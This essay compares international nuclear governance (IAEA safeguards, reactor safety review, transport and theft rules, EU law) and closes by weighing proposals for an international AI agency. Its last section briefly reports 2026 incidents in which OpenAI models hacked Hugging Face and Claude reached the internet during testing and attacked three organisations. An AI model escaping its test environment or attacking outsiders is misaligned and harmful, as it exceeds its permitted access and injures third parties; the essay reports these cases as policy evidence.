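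According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's summary of the meeting, the groups found 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance and 164 challenges, and made 57 suggestions. Seventy-nine parties gave presentations, so the average country received about two challenges and fewer than one suggestion. Switzerland received four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts, according to ENSI (2026). Each group must agree on its report by consensus, and the country under review is a member of the group. The groups also applied different standards, despite a checklist meant to prevent this.

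This is mild treatment, but the parties are supposed to explain in their next reports, to the same audience, what they have done about each challenge. Thirty-three parties asked no written questions, though most of these have no nuclear plants. The meeting also reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration and recorded that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with its principles, a conclusion based on what governments wrote about themselves. The parties will meet next in April 2029.

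One party told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because armed conflict had cost it control of a nuclear plant. The summary does not name the party or the country responsible, but a footnote shows that the plant was Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, and that some parties disputed the statement. The UK government named Russia in its own speech, saying that the Russian presence was preventing Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control.

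### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Its six reactors no longer generate electricity, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps run on outside power. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reports that each side routinely accuses the other of military activity that endangers the plant.

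The Agency has kept experts there since September 2022 and also has teams at Ukraine's other affected plants. They observe, report publicly and pass messages between the two sides. Grossi has drawn up seven "pillars" for nuclear safety in wartime, the fourth of which is a secure power supply from the grid. According to the IAEA, he told the Board early in 2026 that the war remained "the world's biggest threat to nuclear safety".

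On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its last external power line, for the 28th time since the war began, and had to run its cooling on diesel generators. Two days later, World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that the Agency was arranging a local ceasefire so that crews could repair the line. The ceasefire took effect on 5 December. It was the ninth the Agency had brokered around the plant, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), and an Agency team went to observe the repairs. The plant had said it had enough fuel for more than ten days, after receiving 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March.

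The Agency's safety mission at Zaporizhzhia is the most continuous it has ever had at a power plant. It has probably lowered the risk of an accident, because without it neither army would have trusted the other to let repair crews work. The Agency cannot order anyone to stop shooting, deliver diesel or change how the plant is run. It needs the agreement of Ukraine, which owns the plant, and of Russia, which controls access to it. Safeguards inspectors have a legal right to check the fuel there under Ukraine's agreement with the Agency, but no treaty gives the safety experts a right to be there, and they would have to leave if Russia withdrew its consent.

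## What do the nuclear rules that fall in between show?

Three sets of nuclear rules follow neither the safeguards pattern nor the reactor safety pattern. The rules for shipping radioactive cargo are largely binding, even though they are safety rules. Like safeguards, the rules against theft concern bomb material, but they leave each state to police itself. The European Union has made parts of reactor safety binding on its members, and it went further with Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, which had to close Soviet-designed reactors to join.

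| | Radioactive cargo by sea and air | Protection against theft | EU reactor safety law | EU terms for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Binding, but a state can opt out of the air rules | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| **Standard** | Binding and detailed | Binding but general | Binding: exact for radiation doses, general for reactors | Binding: closure by a set date |
| **Inspection** | By each state's own officials | By each state's own officials | States must invite foreign reviewers | Hardly needed |
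| **Consequence** | Carriers refuse the cargo; states set their own penalties | No set penalty; another party can bring a legal case unless the state has opted out | EU court can fine a state | No membership |

### Cargo that crosses borders

In July 1959 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Agency to draft recommendations on moving radioactive material. Most countries then based their rules on American ones, which dealt mainly with ores and small packages. The Agency published its regulations in 1961. Fairbairn, in *The IAEA Transport Regulations*, calls them "model regulations", which the Board recommended to governments and transport organisations as a basis for their own.

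The regulations put most of the burden on the shipper, who has to make the package safe enough that the carrier need only follow a few simple rules. A "Type A" package must withstand rough handling and bad weather, and its contents are limited so that losing all of them in a crash would be tolerable. A "Type B" package can hold more, but it must be designed to survive a severe crash followed by an intense fire. If a Type B design meets the strictest requirements, only the country where it originates has to approve it. Otherwise every country on the route has to approve it.

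The recommendations became binding because other organisations adopted them. According to the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material*, the UN copies the requirements into its model rules for all dangerous goods, and the codes for sea and air cargo draw on those model rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, issued its code as a recommendation in 1965. IMO's *The International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code* explains that it became mandatory in January 2004 under the main treaty on safety at sea. A separate code for ships that carry spent fuel, plutonium or high-level waste was voluntary in 1993 and mandatory by January 2001, according to IMO's *INF Code*.

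For air cargo, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires each state to ensure compliance with a detailed technical manual. ICAO's *The Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air* (2011) describes the manual as binding on a state unless the state formally notifies ICAO that it cannot accept the manual's binding nature. States can also publish narrower variations, and ICAO reports that more than 50 have done so. Many of these variations make the rules stricter. Belgium, for example, requires prior authorisation for any radioactive cargo passing through the country.

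International traffic explains much of this. ICAO's rules are binding for international flights but only recommended for domestic ones, although the package and the danger are the same. The IAEA leaves land transport to national governments. In Europe, where lorries and trains cross borders all the time, governments have made separate agreements for road, rail and the Rhine.

Cross-border harm cannot be the only reason the transport rules are binding, because Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders too. A shipper needs other countries to let the cargo in, whereas a reactor stays in one place and needs no foreign permission to run. Airlines must check each dangerous package against a list before accepting it, so a country whose packages fall short soon cannot send them, even without international inspectors or a Security Council vote. States still do the official inspections and set the penalties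 themselves, and ICAO only recommends that they punish a shipper when another country reports a violation.

Uniform rules also save everyone trouble. In the mid-1980s, 52 governments answered an IAEA questionnaire. All of them based their domestic rules on international ones, and about 80 percent used the IAEA's text directly (O'Sullivan, *International consensus for the safe transport of radioactive material*). When the sea code became mandatory, IMO's Secretary-General said the aim was to make regulations uniform worldwide (MarineLink, 2004). By then, most countries probably had to change little.

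No disaster forced governments to act, either. O'Sullivan, who worked for the Agency, knew of no death or injury caused by the radioactivity of cargo carried under the regulations. By O'Sullivan's count, about 38 million packages were shipped each year, most of them for medicine and industry.

The transport rules also weaken the objection that putting detailed codes into the Convention on Nuclear Safety would have frozen them. For cargo, governments wrote a short, stable duty into a treaty and kept the details in a separate document. ICAO can amend its manual while an edition is in force, and states must then comply with the amendment. An IMO committee can change most of the sea code on a two-year cycle without a new treaty. The IAEA published the latest edition of its own transport regulations in December 2025, after a four-year review. Governments could have tied themselves to the Agency's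 reactor codes in the same way.

It would have cost them much more, though, because a shipper can replace a steel drum fairly cheaply, while rebuilding a reactor to meet a new standard can cost more than the reactor is worth. Even the cargo rules phase out old equipment slowly. According to WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025), some packages that meet the 1985 rules can stay in use until the end of 2035. WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's association, also says that the reviewers accepted many of its proposals and none of the government proposals that it thought inappropriate. WNTI may be overstating its influence, but governments can agree on a binding standard more easily when the industry that has to follow it has helped to write it.

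### Protection against theft

Thieves who stole 8 kilograms of plutonium from a badly guarded store could build a bomb and use it in any country, so the theft would endanger foreigners about as much as a government diverting the same plutonium. Yet international inspectors check the accounts and not the locks and guards, which shows that danger to other countries is not enough to produce international inspection.

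As Hibbs notes, the Statute does not mention nuclear security. The Agency issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material in 1972. ElBaradei and colleagues write that these are not binding, but that states receiving the Agency's help have to apply them. Some governments also require equivalent protection in their bilateral nuclear agreements. Suppliers that had shown little interest in how safely a customer ran its reactor did care whether someone might steal the fuel. This fits the explanation that they worried mostly about their own material ending up in someone else's bomb.

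The first treaty on the subject, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980. It requires its parties to make the theft of nuclear material a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects. But its protection requirements applied only to material in international transport, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-24*. The treaty required guards for plutonium crossing the sea but did not say how to guard it in storage after it arrived. As with safety, governments accepted binding rules for material moving between countries before they accepted any for material at home.

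The effort to close that gap took 17 years. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006), experts began discussing a revision in 1999 and concluded in May 2001, four months before the 11 September attacks, that the system clearly needed strengthening. In 2004 Austria and 24 other governments, none of them from Africa or Latin America, proposed an amendment. A conference of 88 states adopted it by consensus in July 2005, but it came into force only on 8 May 2016. Hibbs writes that many developing countries resisted expanding the Agency's security work, and that many states think the security risk is less acute than the risks of proliferation or reactor accidents.

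The amendment extends the duty to material and plants inside a country. Each party must have laws on protection and an authority to enforce them. It must also apply twelve principles, including several layers of defence and plans for emergencies, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable" (Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2005). Each state bases its protection on its own view of the threat and may leave out material that it reasonably decides does not need protecting. The system should include inspections and "effective sanctions", but the state inspects and punishes its own operators.

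The amendment states twice that responsibility for protection "rests entirely with that State". The Agency receives information about thefts and threats and can pass it on, but it has no right to inspect. No body like the Agency's Board decides whether a state guards its plutonium well enough. Another party can take a dispute about the treaty to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out when it joins. The treaty also excludes military material, and most of the world's highly enriched uranium is military.

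Governments probably accepted this because a state normally wants to stop thieves, so its neighbours have much less reason to suspect it of cheating than when they fear it is building a bomb. A government also wants to prevent accidents, and in both cases other countries have relied on the state's own interest rather than on inspectors. But a poor or corrupt state may guard its material badly even if it is sincerely trying to do better.

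Secrecy is the other likely reason. Details of guards and alarms would help a thief, and one of the twelve principles requires states to keep such information confidential. This justifies limiting what inspectors may write down and take away, but it is a weak reason to exclude them. Safeguards inspectors already enter the same buildings, and under INFCIRC/153 they can read sensitive documents on the state's premises without taking copies home.

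Safeguards incidentally give some protection against theft, because missing plutonium shows up in the accounts no matter who took it. But by then the thieves may have had it for weeks.

### European law on reactor safety

Besides its safeguards inspectors, Euratom has had binding powers over radiation since the 1950s. Its founding treaty provides for maximum doses for workers and the public, which member states must enforce. European Commission officials have a right of access to the stations that monitor radioactivity in air, water and soil. States must also send the Commission their plans for disposing of radioactive waste. In 1988, in a case about the French power station at Cattenom, the Court of Justice ruled that a state must send these plans before it authorises the disposal. But the treaty has no section on power reactors, and for decades governments took this to mean that reactor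 safety was their responsibility alone.

The question reached the Court because Euratom wanted to join the worldwide Convention on Nuclear Safety. An organisation that joins has to declare which of the Convention's subjects fall within its powers. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, listed only radiation protection and informing the public about emergencies. The Commission sued for a longer list, though it accepted that Euratom had no power to regulate the opening and operation of plants.

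In *Commission v Council* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Communities mostly sided with the Commission. It refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between protecting public health and the safety of radiation sources, because protecting health requires controlling the sources. The court held that Euratom could not license a reactor, but could pass a law requiring every member to have a licensing system. Euratom could also set standards for emergency plans. On design and operation, the court relied only on the Commission's power to recommend. It annulled the Council's list as incomplete, and Euratom amended its declaration in 2004.

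A month before the ruling, the Commission had proposed common safety standards and an independent regulator in every country, with the Community monitoring the regulators' work, according to Process Engineering's *A Community approach to nuclear safety* (2002). Several governments with reactors, including Britain and Germany, blocked the plan. The directive that the Council passed in June 2009 kept the independent regulators but gave the Commission no inspectors. Instead, each country must assess its own regulatory system at least every ten years and invite regulators from other countries to review it.

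After Fukushima, a second directive in 2014 went further. It makes avoiding large or early releases of radioactivity a required aim for reactors first licensed for construction after August 2014, and owners of older reactors must make reasonably practicable improvements. At least every six years, the members must also examine one technical subject together, with each country reporting on its own reactors and the others reviewing its report. They began in 2017 with the ageing of plants.

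Unlike governments elsewhere, a European government can therefore no longer refuse outside review. If it does not carry out a directive, the Commission can take it to the Court, which can impose fines. But the reviewers' findings are still recommendations, and a government can avoid fines by obeying the law while still running a mediocre plant. The 2014 directive also sets no numerical limit on accident risk.

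These governments agreed to more than others did partly because they had much less to give up. They already had a common legislature and a court whose rulings they obeyed, so a binding rule on reactors needed no new institution. Their plants are also close together. Even so, the 2009 directive took more than six years to go from proposal to law, and it left the members' own regulators in charge.

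### Closing reactors to join the Union

The Union got much more from countries that wanted to become members. In 1999, shortly before it agreed to open membership talks with them, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria each made a first commitment to close old Soviet-designed reactors. Their accession treaties later turned these promises into law:

| Country | Reactors | Closed at the end of |
|---|---|---|
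| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 and 2 | 2004, 2009 |
| Slovakia | Bohunice V1, both reactors | 2006, 2008 |
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1 and 2, then 3 and 4 | 2002, 2006 |

Closing a reactor by a set date is easy to verify and leaves little to argue about, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety lets each government judge for itself whether a plant is too dangerous to keep running. The Union also paid the three countries several billion euros towards decommissioning, which made closure easier to accept.

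Lithuania and Slovakia kept their promises to close reactors even when doing so became painful. In a referendum in October 2008, a large majority of Lithuanian voters chose to keep the second Ignalina reactor running longer. Turnout was just under half, so the result did not count, and the reactor closed on time. In January 2009, days after Slovakia had shut down its last V1 reactor, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas. The Slovak government announced that it would restart the reactor, and the Commission warned that this would break the accession treaty. The gas came back before Slovakia did anything.

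The Union's judgement about safety was easier to dispute than its leverage. Western governments had long regarded these designs as too costly to bring up to their own standards. But Bulgaria had spent heavily on improving Kozloduy 3 and 4, and in 2002 an IAEA mission found that they now compared well with plants of similar age elsewhere. Bulgaria still had to close them. The Union had no binding safety standard for reactors at the time, so it was holding candidates to a requirement that its existing members had never had to meet.

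That leverage does not work on existing members. Luxembourg has no reactors and has long wanted France to close the Cattenom nuclear plant, a few kilometres from its border. In 2016 its prime minister offered to help pay for the closure. The plant is still running, and no European law gives Luxembourg or the Commission the power to shut it.

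## Which explanations of the split hold up?

Most explanations of the split address either why governments accepted foreign inspectors for nuclear material or why they refused them for reactor safety, but not both. Governments made both decisions after 1956, when the IAEA Statute gave the same inspectors the same access for both purposes. Conditions that already existed then, such as governments' attachment to their sovereignty, cannot explain the split by themselves. Here, a reason is necessary if the split would probably not have happened without it, and contributory if it only pushed governments further in a direction they were already taking.

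### The owner's own interest in safety

One explanation is that a government that diverts plutonium threatens other countries, while a reactor accident first hurts the country that owns the reactor, so other governments can leave safety to the owner. Paul Szasz wrote in his 1970 legal history of the Agency that its Board and staff had come to feel that a government's interest in running its reactor safely was "a sufficient surety", at least for the small reactors in Agency projects. Monica Washington quotes him in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997) and adds that the Agency never made an uninvited safety inspection.

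This view differs from the claim that accidents affect only the country where they happen. That claim was reasonable in 1960, because hardly any accident had yet affected another country, but Chernobyl refuted it. Two Agency officials, Flakus and Johnson, later recalled the lesson in the IAEA Bulletin (1998) as "a nuclear accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". Yet governments turned down binding safety rules again within months of Chernobyl, when they knew how far fallout could travel. The rules against theft also leave each state to inspect itself, so danger to other countries is evidently not enough to bring in outside inspectors.

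The government's motive explains more of the split. A government normally wants to prevent thefts and accidents, but it is itself the suspect when nuclear material is diverted to weapons. Park argues in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that people who call the NPT a failure because of North Korea overlook that inspectors exposed the violations but had no power to stop them.

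A government can want to prevent accidents and still be unwilling to pay for it, though. Armenia shut its Medzamor power station in 1989, after an earthquake, and reopened it a few years later because the country was severely short of electricity. A country bears all the losses from closing a reactor but only part of the harm if it melts down. The self-interest argument therefore does more to explain why governments trusted one another with reactors than to justify that trust.

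Dai (2002) gives a more precise version in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asking whether the victims' governments want to expose treaty violations and whether the victims can easily see them. Under trade treaties, both answers are mostly yes. A firm that loses sales to an illegal import barrier notices it and tells its government, which files the complaint. Under human rights treaties, the victims know what happened, but the violator is their own government, so private groups collect the evidence. Under the NPT, governments badly want to know about a secret bomb programme but may see nothing until the first test, so they pay an international body to look for one.

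Neglected maintenance at a foreign reactor is also hard to see, so by Dai's reasoning, governments that cared only about finding other countries' faults should have wanted reactor inspectors too. But Dai also points out that in many environmental treaties, governments want both to protect their citizens from other countries' violations and to spare their own industries the cost of complying. Governments with reactors were in the same position. They had good reason to worry about plants across the border, but also about their own plants if inspectors came.

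### Inspecting other people's plants

Critics of the NPT are harsher, arguing that the great powers imposed safeguards on others that they did not have to accept themselves, and opposed safety inspection because it would have reached their own reactors. The distribution of reactors makes this plausible. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, counted 396 operating power reactors in February 1987. The United States had 100 of them, the Soviet Union 50, France 49 and Britain 38. These four weapon states had about 60 percent of the world's power reactors, so any serious reactor inspectorate would have spent most of its time in countries that safeguards largely exempt.

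Dai notes that a government voting for an international body to check human rights abroad is also voting for checks on itself. Under the NPT, the weapon states could support mandatory safeguards for other countries without having to accept them themselves.

The history of safety proposals fits this explanation only roughly. Governments with many reactors were more likely to object, but not all of them did. The United States resisted binding rules after Chernobyl and led the opposition to the Swiss amendment in 2015. But Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory standards with inspections in 1986, even though West Germany had 21 reactors. Austria and West Germany suggested safeguards as one possible model. France, which had nuclear weapons and a large nuclear industry, wanted stricter action in 2011.

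Two other cases help to separate the effect of the great powers' exemption from the effect of suspicion of governments. In the 1960s, suppliers could have required safety inspections at the reactors they sold without opening their own to inspection, but they did not press for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the opposite case. It gives international inspectors a right to visit chemical plants in every member state, including the United States, Russia and China, although American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

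| | Great powers exempt | Great powers included |
|---|---|---|
| **Government is the suspect** | NPT: inspection by right | Chemical Weapons Convention: inspection by right |
| **Government shares the aim** | Reactor exports in the 1960s: suppliers did not press for safety inspection | Reactor safety since 1979: governments refused inspection by right |

Governments accepted inspectors where they suspected one another of cheating, whether or not the great powers were exempt. Four cases are too few to prove much, and these differ in other ways. For example, the chemical treaty bans the weapons for everyone, so no country could complain that others had special rights. The NPT still needed the exemption, because in 1968 the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory.

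### What suppliers asked for

Countries that wanted reactors and fuel had to accept the seller's terms, which could include inspection. This bargaining continued inside the Agency after 1970. Hibbs reports that governments linked growth in the safeguards budget to growth in the fund that pays for technical help to members. By 1994 the safeguards budget had risen from $1.2 million a year to about $100 million, and the fund from about $5 million to about $50 million. Some participants regarded the arrangement as a cynical compromise. According to GAO, many developing countries thought safeguards did not concern them and supported the programme in return for assistance.

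This explains how the sellers got inspectors in, but they could have demanded safety inspectors on the same terms. They may have chosen not to partly because it would have hurt their sales. Washington notes that a containment building or a remote site can multiply the capital a plant needs. A supplier that insisted on such things would have made its reactors more expensive than a competitor's, whereas safeguards cost the buyer little. She adds that the Agency had weak leverage once it had delivered its help.

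Developing countries and weapon states had settled how to share the budget between technical assistance and safeguards, which probably made safety inspections harder to introduce later. GAO found that developing countries might oppose inspections that competed with technical assistance for funds, and that weapon states might see them as drawing money from safeguards.

By the 1980s suppliers' leverage was also of little use for safety, because the countries with the most reactors were mostly suppliers themselves. The European Union got Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close reactors by treaty because they wanted to join it. Nobody had comparable leverage over the United States or France.

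### Regulators and sovereignty

Governments have usually explained the split by saying that reactor safety is a national responsibility. The American ambassador to the Agency told GAO that setting safety standards and inspecting plants were "jealously guarded national prerogatives" in most countries. American officials also gave a better argument. A regulator has to decide how much a country should pay to reduce a risk, which is a political choice. Safeguards inspectors make no such choice when they check whether nuclear material is where the state says it is. The US Department of Energy said that governments had given up "a limited measure of sovereignty" to safeguards without handing over the regulation or running of their plants.

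That difference is real, but it is a reason to oppose binding standards more than visits. After Chernobyl, some members proposed that governments accept a team of reviewers whenever the Agency asked, and that the Secretariat tell the Board when a government ignored the team's advice. The advice would still not have been binding. Neither proposal became an obligation, and the similar plan of 2011 failed too. Governments wanted to protect their right to decide, and also to avoid the pressure that an unwelcome report would bring.

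Sovereignty alone cannot explain why safeguards became binding and reactor safety did not, because governments defended it just as hard against safeguards. Ozga found that they rejected control measures for this reason from the 1946 negotiations onwards. Secrecy alone does not explain the difference either, although NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and other threats, attributes the early reluctance to co-operate on safety to it. Safeguards inspectors visit enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are more secret than power stations.

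Countries' wish to protect their own regulators explains the refusals of 1986 and 2011 much better than it explains the lapse of safety inspections in the 1960s. In the 1950s few countries had an experienced reactor regulator to protect, and the dispute that led the Board to separate safety from safeguards was about safeguards. By 1986, 26 member countries had power reactors, and their officials and companies were used to running them without foreign supervision.

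Some companies were willing to let outsiders in. Washington writes that after Chernobyl, nuclear operators began to rethink their resistance to outside regulation because they feared that a frightened public would stop the industry's growth. They wanted the credibility of outside review with as little exposure as possible, and WANO, the international system they set up for themselves, keeps its reports confidential.

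European law shows that reactor safety rules can be binding, since a court can fine a government that does not carry them out. But the Union's members refused to give the Commission its own inspectors and kept the right to inspect reactors themselves. They did so even though they already obeyed a common court, which is strong evidence that officials defend the power to inspect.

### The missing treaty

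Lawyers often point out that the NPT obliges governments to accept safeguards inspectors, while no treaty does the same for safety. Washington lists this gap as the first obstacle to international safety regulation, and Hibbs traces the end of the Agency's safety inspections to it. A treaty also helps secure funding for inspections, because governments find it harder to cut work that the law requires.

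As an explanation of the original choice, this nearly restates the question, because governments could have negotiated a safety treaty. When they negotiated one in 1994, they left out inspectors. The treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft doesn't provide for inspectors either.

The legal anchor does explain why the difference lasted. In 1976 the Board could replace routine safety inspections by approving a new document. It could not have dropped safeguards inspections this way, because dozens of governments had signed agreements that required them. Each new agreement also gave the Agency more staff and experience. In *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'*, Brown (2012) argues that governments' repeated requests for the Agency's services turned it from a pawn of the superpowers into an authority that can demand compliance, above all on non-proliferation. The Agency never developed a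 similar practice of inspecting for safety.

### What inspectors can measure

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but no instrument measures how safely people run a reactor. An old plant may lack equipment that a new one must have, yet its operators may compensate with stricter procedures, so someone has to judge each departure from the standard on its merits. Washington notes that it is hard even to prove that one national approach to regulation is safer than another. Reactor designs also vary, so an inspectorate in 1987 would have needed experts on pressurised-water, boiling-water, heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors, and on the Soviet RBMK, which no other country used.

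The history of safeguards suggests this was not the main reason. Diplomats wrote safeguards into the Statute before anyone had a working method of verification, and governments signed the NPT before the Agency had a figure for how much missing material it should be able to detect. At a large reprocessing plant, material accountancy still cannot detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material from a year's throughput. Governments decided they wanted inspection, then accepted the precision they could get.

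Some parts of safety are also as easy to check as a stock of fuel. Laboratories can crash-test a shipping package, and anyone can see whether a government has shut a reactor by the agreed date. The thickness of a vault door is measurable, but no treaty provides for inspectors to measure it. Nor does a right to visit need an exact standard, since the Agency's invited teams compare a plant with good practice elsewhere and record their opinions.

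Cost is a more practical objection, and the State Department expected safety inspections to cost more than safeguards. In 1986 safeguards cost about $54 million, including $16 million in voluntary support, and covered about 900 sites, or roughly $60,000 each. At ten times that rate, inspecting all 396 reactors for safety would have cost about $240 million a year. That was far beyond the Agency's budget, but it came to about $600,000 per reactor, which Agency officials thought would be a small fraction of what countries spent on building and running the plants. Finding inspectors would have been harder than finding the money. A former chairman of the American regulator doubted that the Agency could recruit enough qualified people, and the manager of the Agency's operational reviews worried that it might take them from safeguards.

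### Standards that age or sink

Some opponents of binding rules argue that international standards would make reactors less safe. If all governments have to agree, they will settle on what the weakest can accept. Operators in stricter countries could then cite the international rule against their own regulator. The United States warned of a "lowest common denominator" in 1988, and the lawyer Louise de La Fayette made a similar argument in 1993. A treaty might also fix rules that become obsolete as engineers learn more. That fear kept detailed standards out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

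The treaty's history gives the first argument some support, because the search for consensus in 2015 turned a proposed amendment into a nonbinding declaration. But governments can do more than a minimum standard requires, and many of the national variations to the air cargo rules are stricter than the common text. The cargo codes also show that binding standards can be kept up to date. The preamble of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), mentions international guidelines that are "updated from time to time", so a duty to follow them would have kept pace with engineering.

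These arguments are good reasons to keep technical detail out of a treaty, but they have little bearing on inspection. A government that did not want foreign inspectors could use them as easily as one that sincerely feared weak standards.

### Does undivided responsibility make reactors safer?

Many regulators argue that keeping responsibility in one place makes reactors safer. Safety depends on daily decisions, such as whether to replace a worn valve now or at the next shutdown, and only the company running the plant can make them. The company therefore holds the prime responsibility, and a national regulator that can withdraw its licence watches it closely. If an international inspector also approved the plant, the company and the regulator might both relax, and after an accident each of the three could blame the others. In its early years the Agency itself feared that it would share the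 moral or even legal liability for an accident at a plant it had checked.

There is a little evidence for the danger that a favourable report from abroad becomes a substitute for improvement. Jack Barkenbus, a political scientist, suggested that governments hosting review missions may be less interested in the advice than in being told their reactors are safe.

Critics reply that how well undivided responsibility works depends on who holds it. The Soviet government had it, knew about the fault in the RBMK's control rods and left the reactors running. Japan had it and kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Internationalizing Nuclear Safety* (Barkenbus and Forsberg, 1995) argues for collective responsibility instead, because the future of nuclear energy could depend on international arrangements that create a strong and uniform safety culture. Eight years earlier,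 in *Nuclear power safety and the role of international organization* (1987), Barkenbus had doubted that governments would accept a powerful international regulator and thought gradual changes at the Agency more likely.

An outside check does not have to divide responsibility. Under INFCIRC/153 the state keeps its own accounts and the IAEA audits them, and nobody concludes that this makes the state less answerable for missing plutonium. The Department of Energy pointed out that safeguards had left national regulatory powers intact, which undermined the claim that inspection must blur them. European regulators also continue to license their own reactors after foreign reviewers visit.

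The argument about divided responsibility is strong against an international body that licenses reactors, because two authorities could each assume the other had checked, but weak against inspectors who only report what they find. Nobody can test it properly, because every country with reactors has kept the responsibility national and there is no other system to compare.

### Necessary and contributory reasons

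Two reasons look necessary to explain the split. Governments accepted safeguards inspectors because they suspected one another of wanting the bomb, and without that suspicion nothing would have justified inspectors at every civil plant. For reactors, most governments trusted the owner's self-interest to keep them safe. The exceptions support this, since the governments that asked for mandatory inspections after Chernobyl no longer thought national supervision was enough.

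The other necessary reason is that nobody could make the countries with the most reactors accept safety inspectors. Even strong distrust after Chernobyl did not lead to an inspectorate, because the countries that objected owned the plants, supplied the technology and paid most of the Agency's budget. Exempting the great powers from safeguards was also necessary to get the NPT in 1968, but the chemical treaty shows that inspection does not always require such an exemption.

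The remaining reasons played a smaller part in the split. Governments would probably have refused binding safety rules anyway, but the defence of national regulators made that refusal firmer. The NPT kept the Board from giving up safeguards the way it gave up safety inspections. The difficulty of measuring safety and the fear that standards would become obsolete mostly shaped what the Convention on Nuclear Safety contains. These problems would have made a binding safety regime worse or more expensive, but governments accepted similar defects in safeguards.

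The evidence cannot separate some reasons at all. The industrial countries that accepted safeguards mostly wanted foreign fuel and also had either a protector or no dangerous neighbour, so it is unclear how much the offer of technology mattered by itself. When an official from a country with many reactors said that national responsibility was safer, we cannot tell from the statement whether the official believed it or was protecting an industry from inspection.

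Chance may also have mattered more than these explanations allow. The Board separated safety from safeguards in 1959 and 1960 partly to get a disputed document approved. If it had kept one team of inspectors for both, as the Preparatory Commission had suggested, governments negotiating the NPT eight years later would have had to decide whether to remove safety from the inspectors' work. They might well have removed it, since the industrial countries wanted inspection kept narrow.

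## Which of the political reasons apply to AI?

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI that far outperforms people at most mental work. Companies or governments that passed a set level of capability would have to answer to an international authority, which could inspect and audit them, enforce safety standards and restrict the release of their systems (Klein and Patrick, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea.

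The IAEA has no such powers over reactor safety. OpenAI's founders were asking governments to accept powers over AI that they had refused to accept over reactor safety. Governments mostly trusted the reactors' owners and could not compel the countries with the most plants.

### Proposals modelled on the nuclear rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would set standards for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and check that governments and companies followed them. It would also help other countries share the benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same purpose as the NPT's export rule. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. Training a frontier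 model takes tens of thousands of these chips running for months, so a country without them could hardly build one.

Belfield expects this to take years or decades. National testing bodies would first compare results, and governments would agree on standards at summits. The agency would then check that companies had published what they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last. But he does not clearly separate safeguards from safety. He likens shared tests for AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", although IAEA safeguards do not assess safety. His agency would inspect for safety with the right of entry that safeguards inspectors have.

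Klein and Patrick discuss a looser bargain based on Article IV of the NPT. Rich countries would offer technology, computing power and money to countries that meet safety standards and give up certain kinds of AI development. Klein and Patrick expect governments to settle on something milder, closer to the international funds that buy vaccines for poor countries. They think the conditions will be less strict than the NPT's because nuclear energy has a clearer link to a catastrophic weapon than AI does.

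*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a government's regulator met minimum standards, and the regulator would deal with the companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified, so governments would not have to decide each time whether to punish a friendly country.

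| | Who answers to outsiders | What a refuser loses | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belfield** | Governments, companies and data centres | Advanced chips | Safeguards and the NPT's export rule |
| **Klein and Patrick** | Countries that receive help | Technology, computing power, money | Article IV of the NPT |
| **Trager and colleagues** | National regulators | Export markets, perhaps chips | Air and sea transport rules |

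### Who bears the harm

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, the direct victims of AI developers' failures were outsiders. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, another American developer, said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The developers were embarrassed and may yet be fined, but they still have their models, whereas the owner of a melted reactor has lost a plant worth billions.

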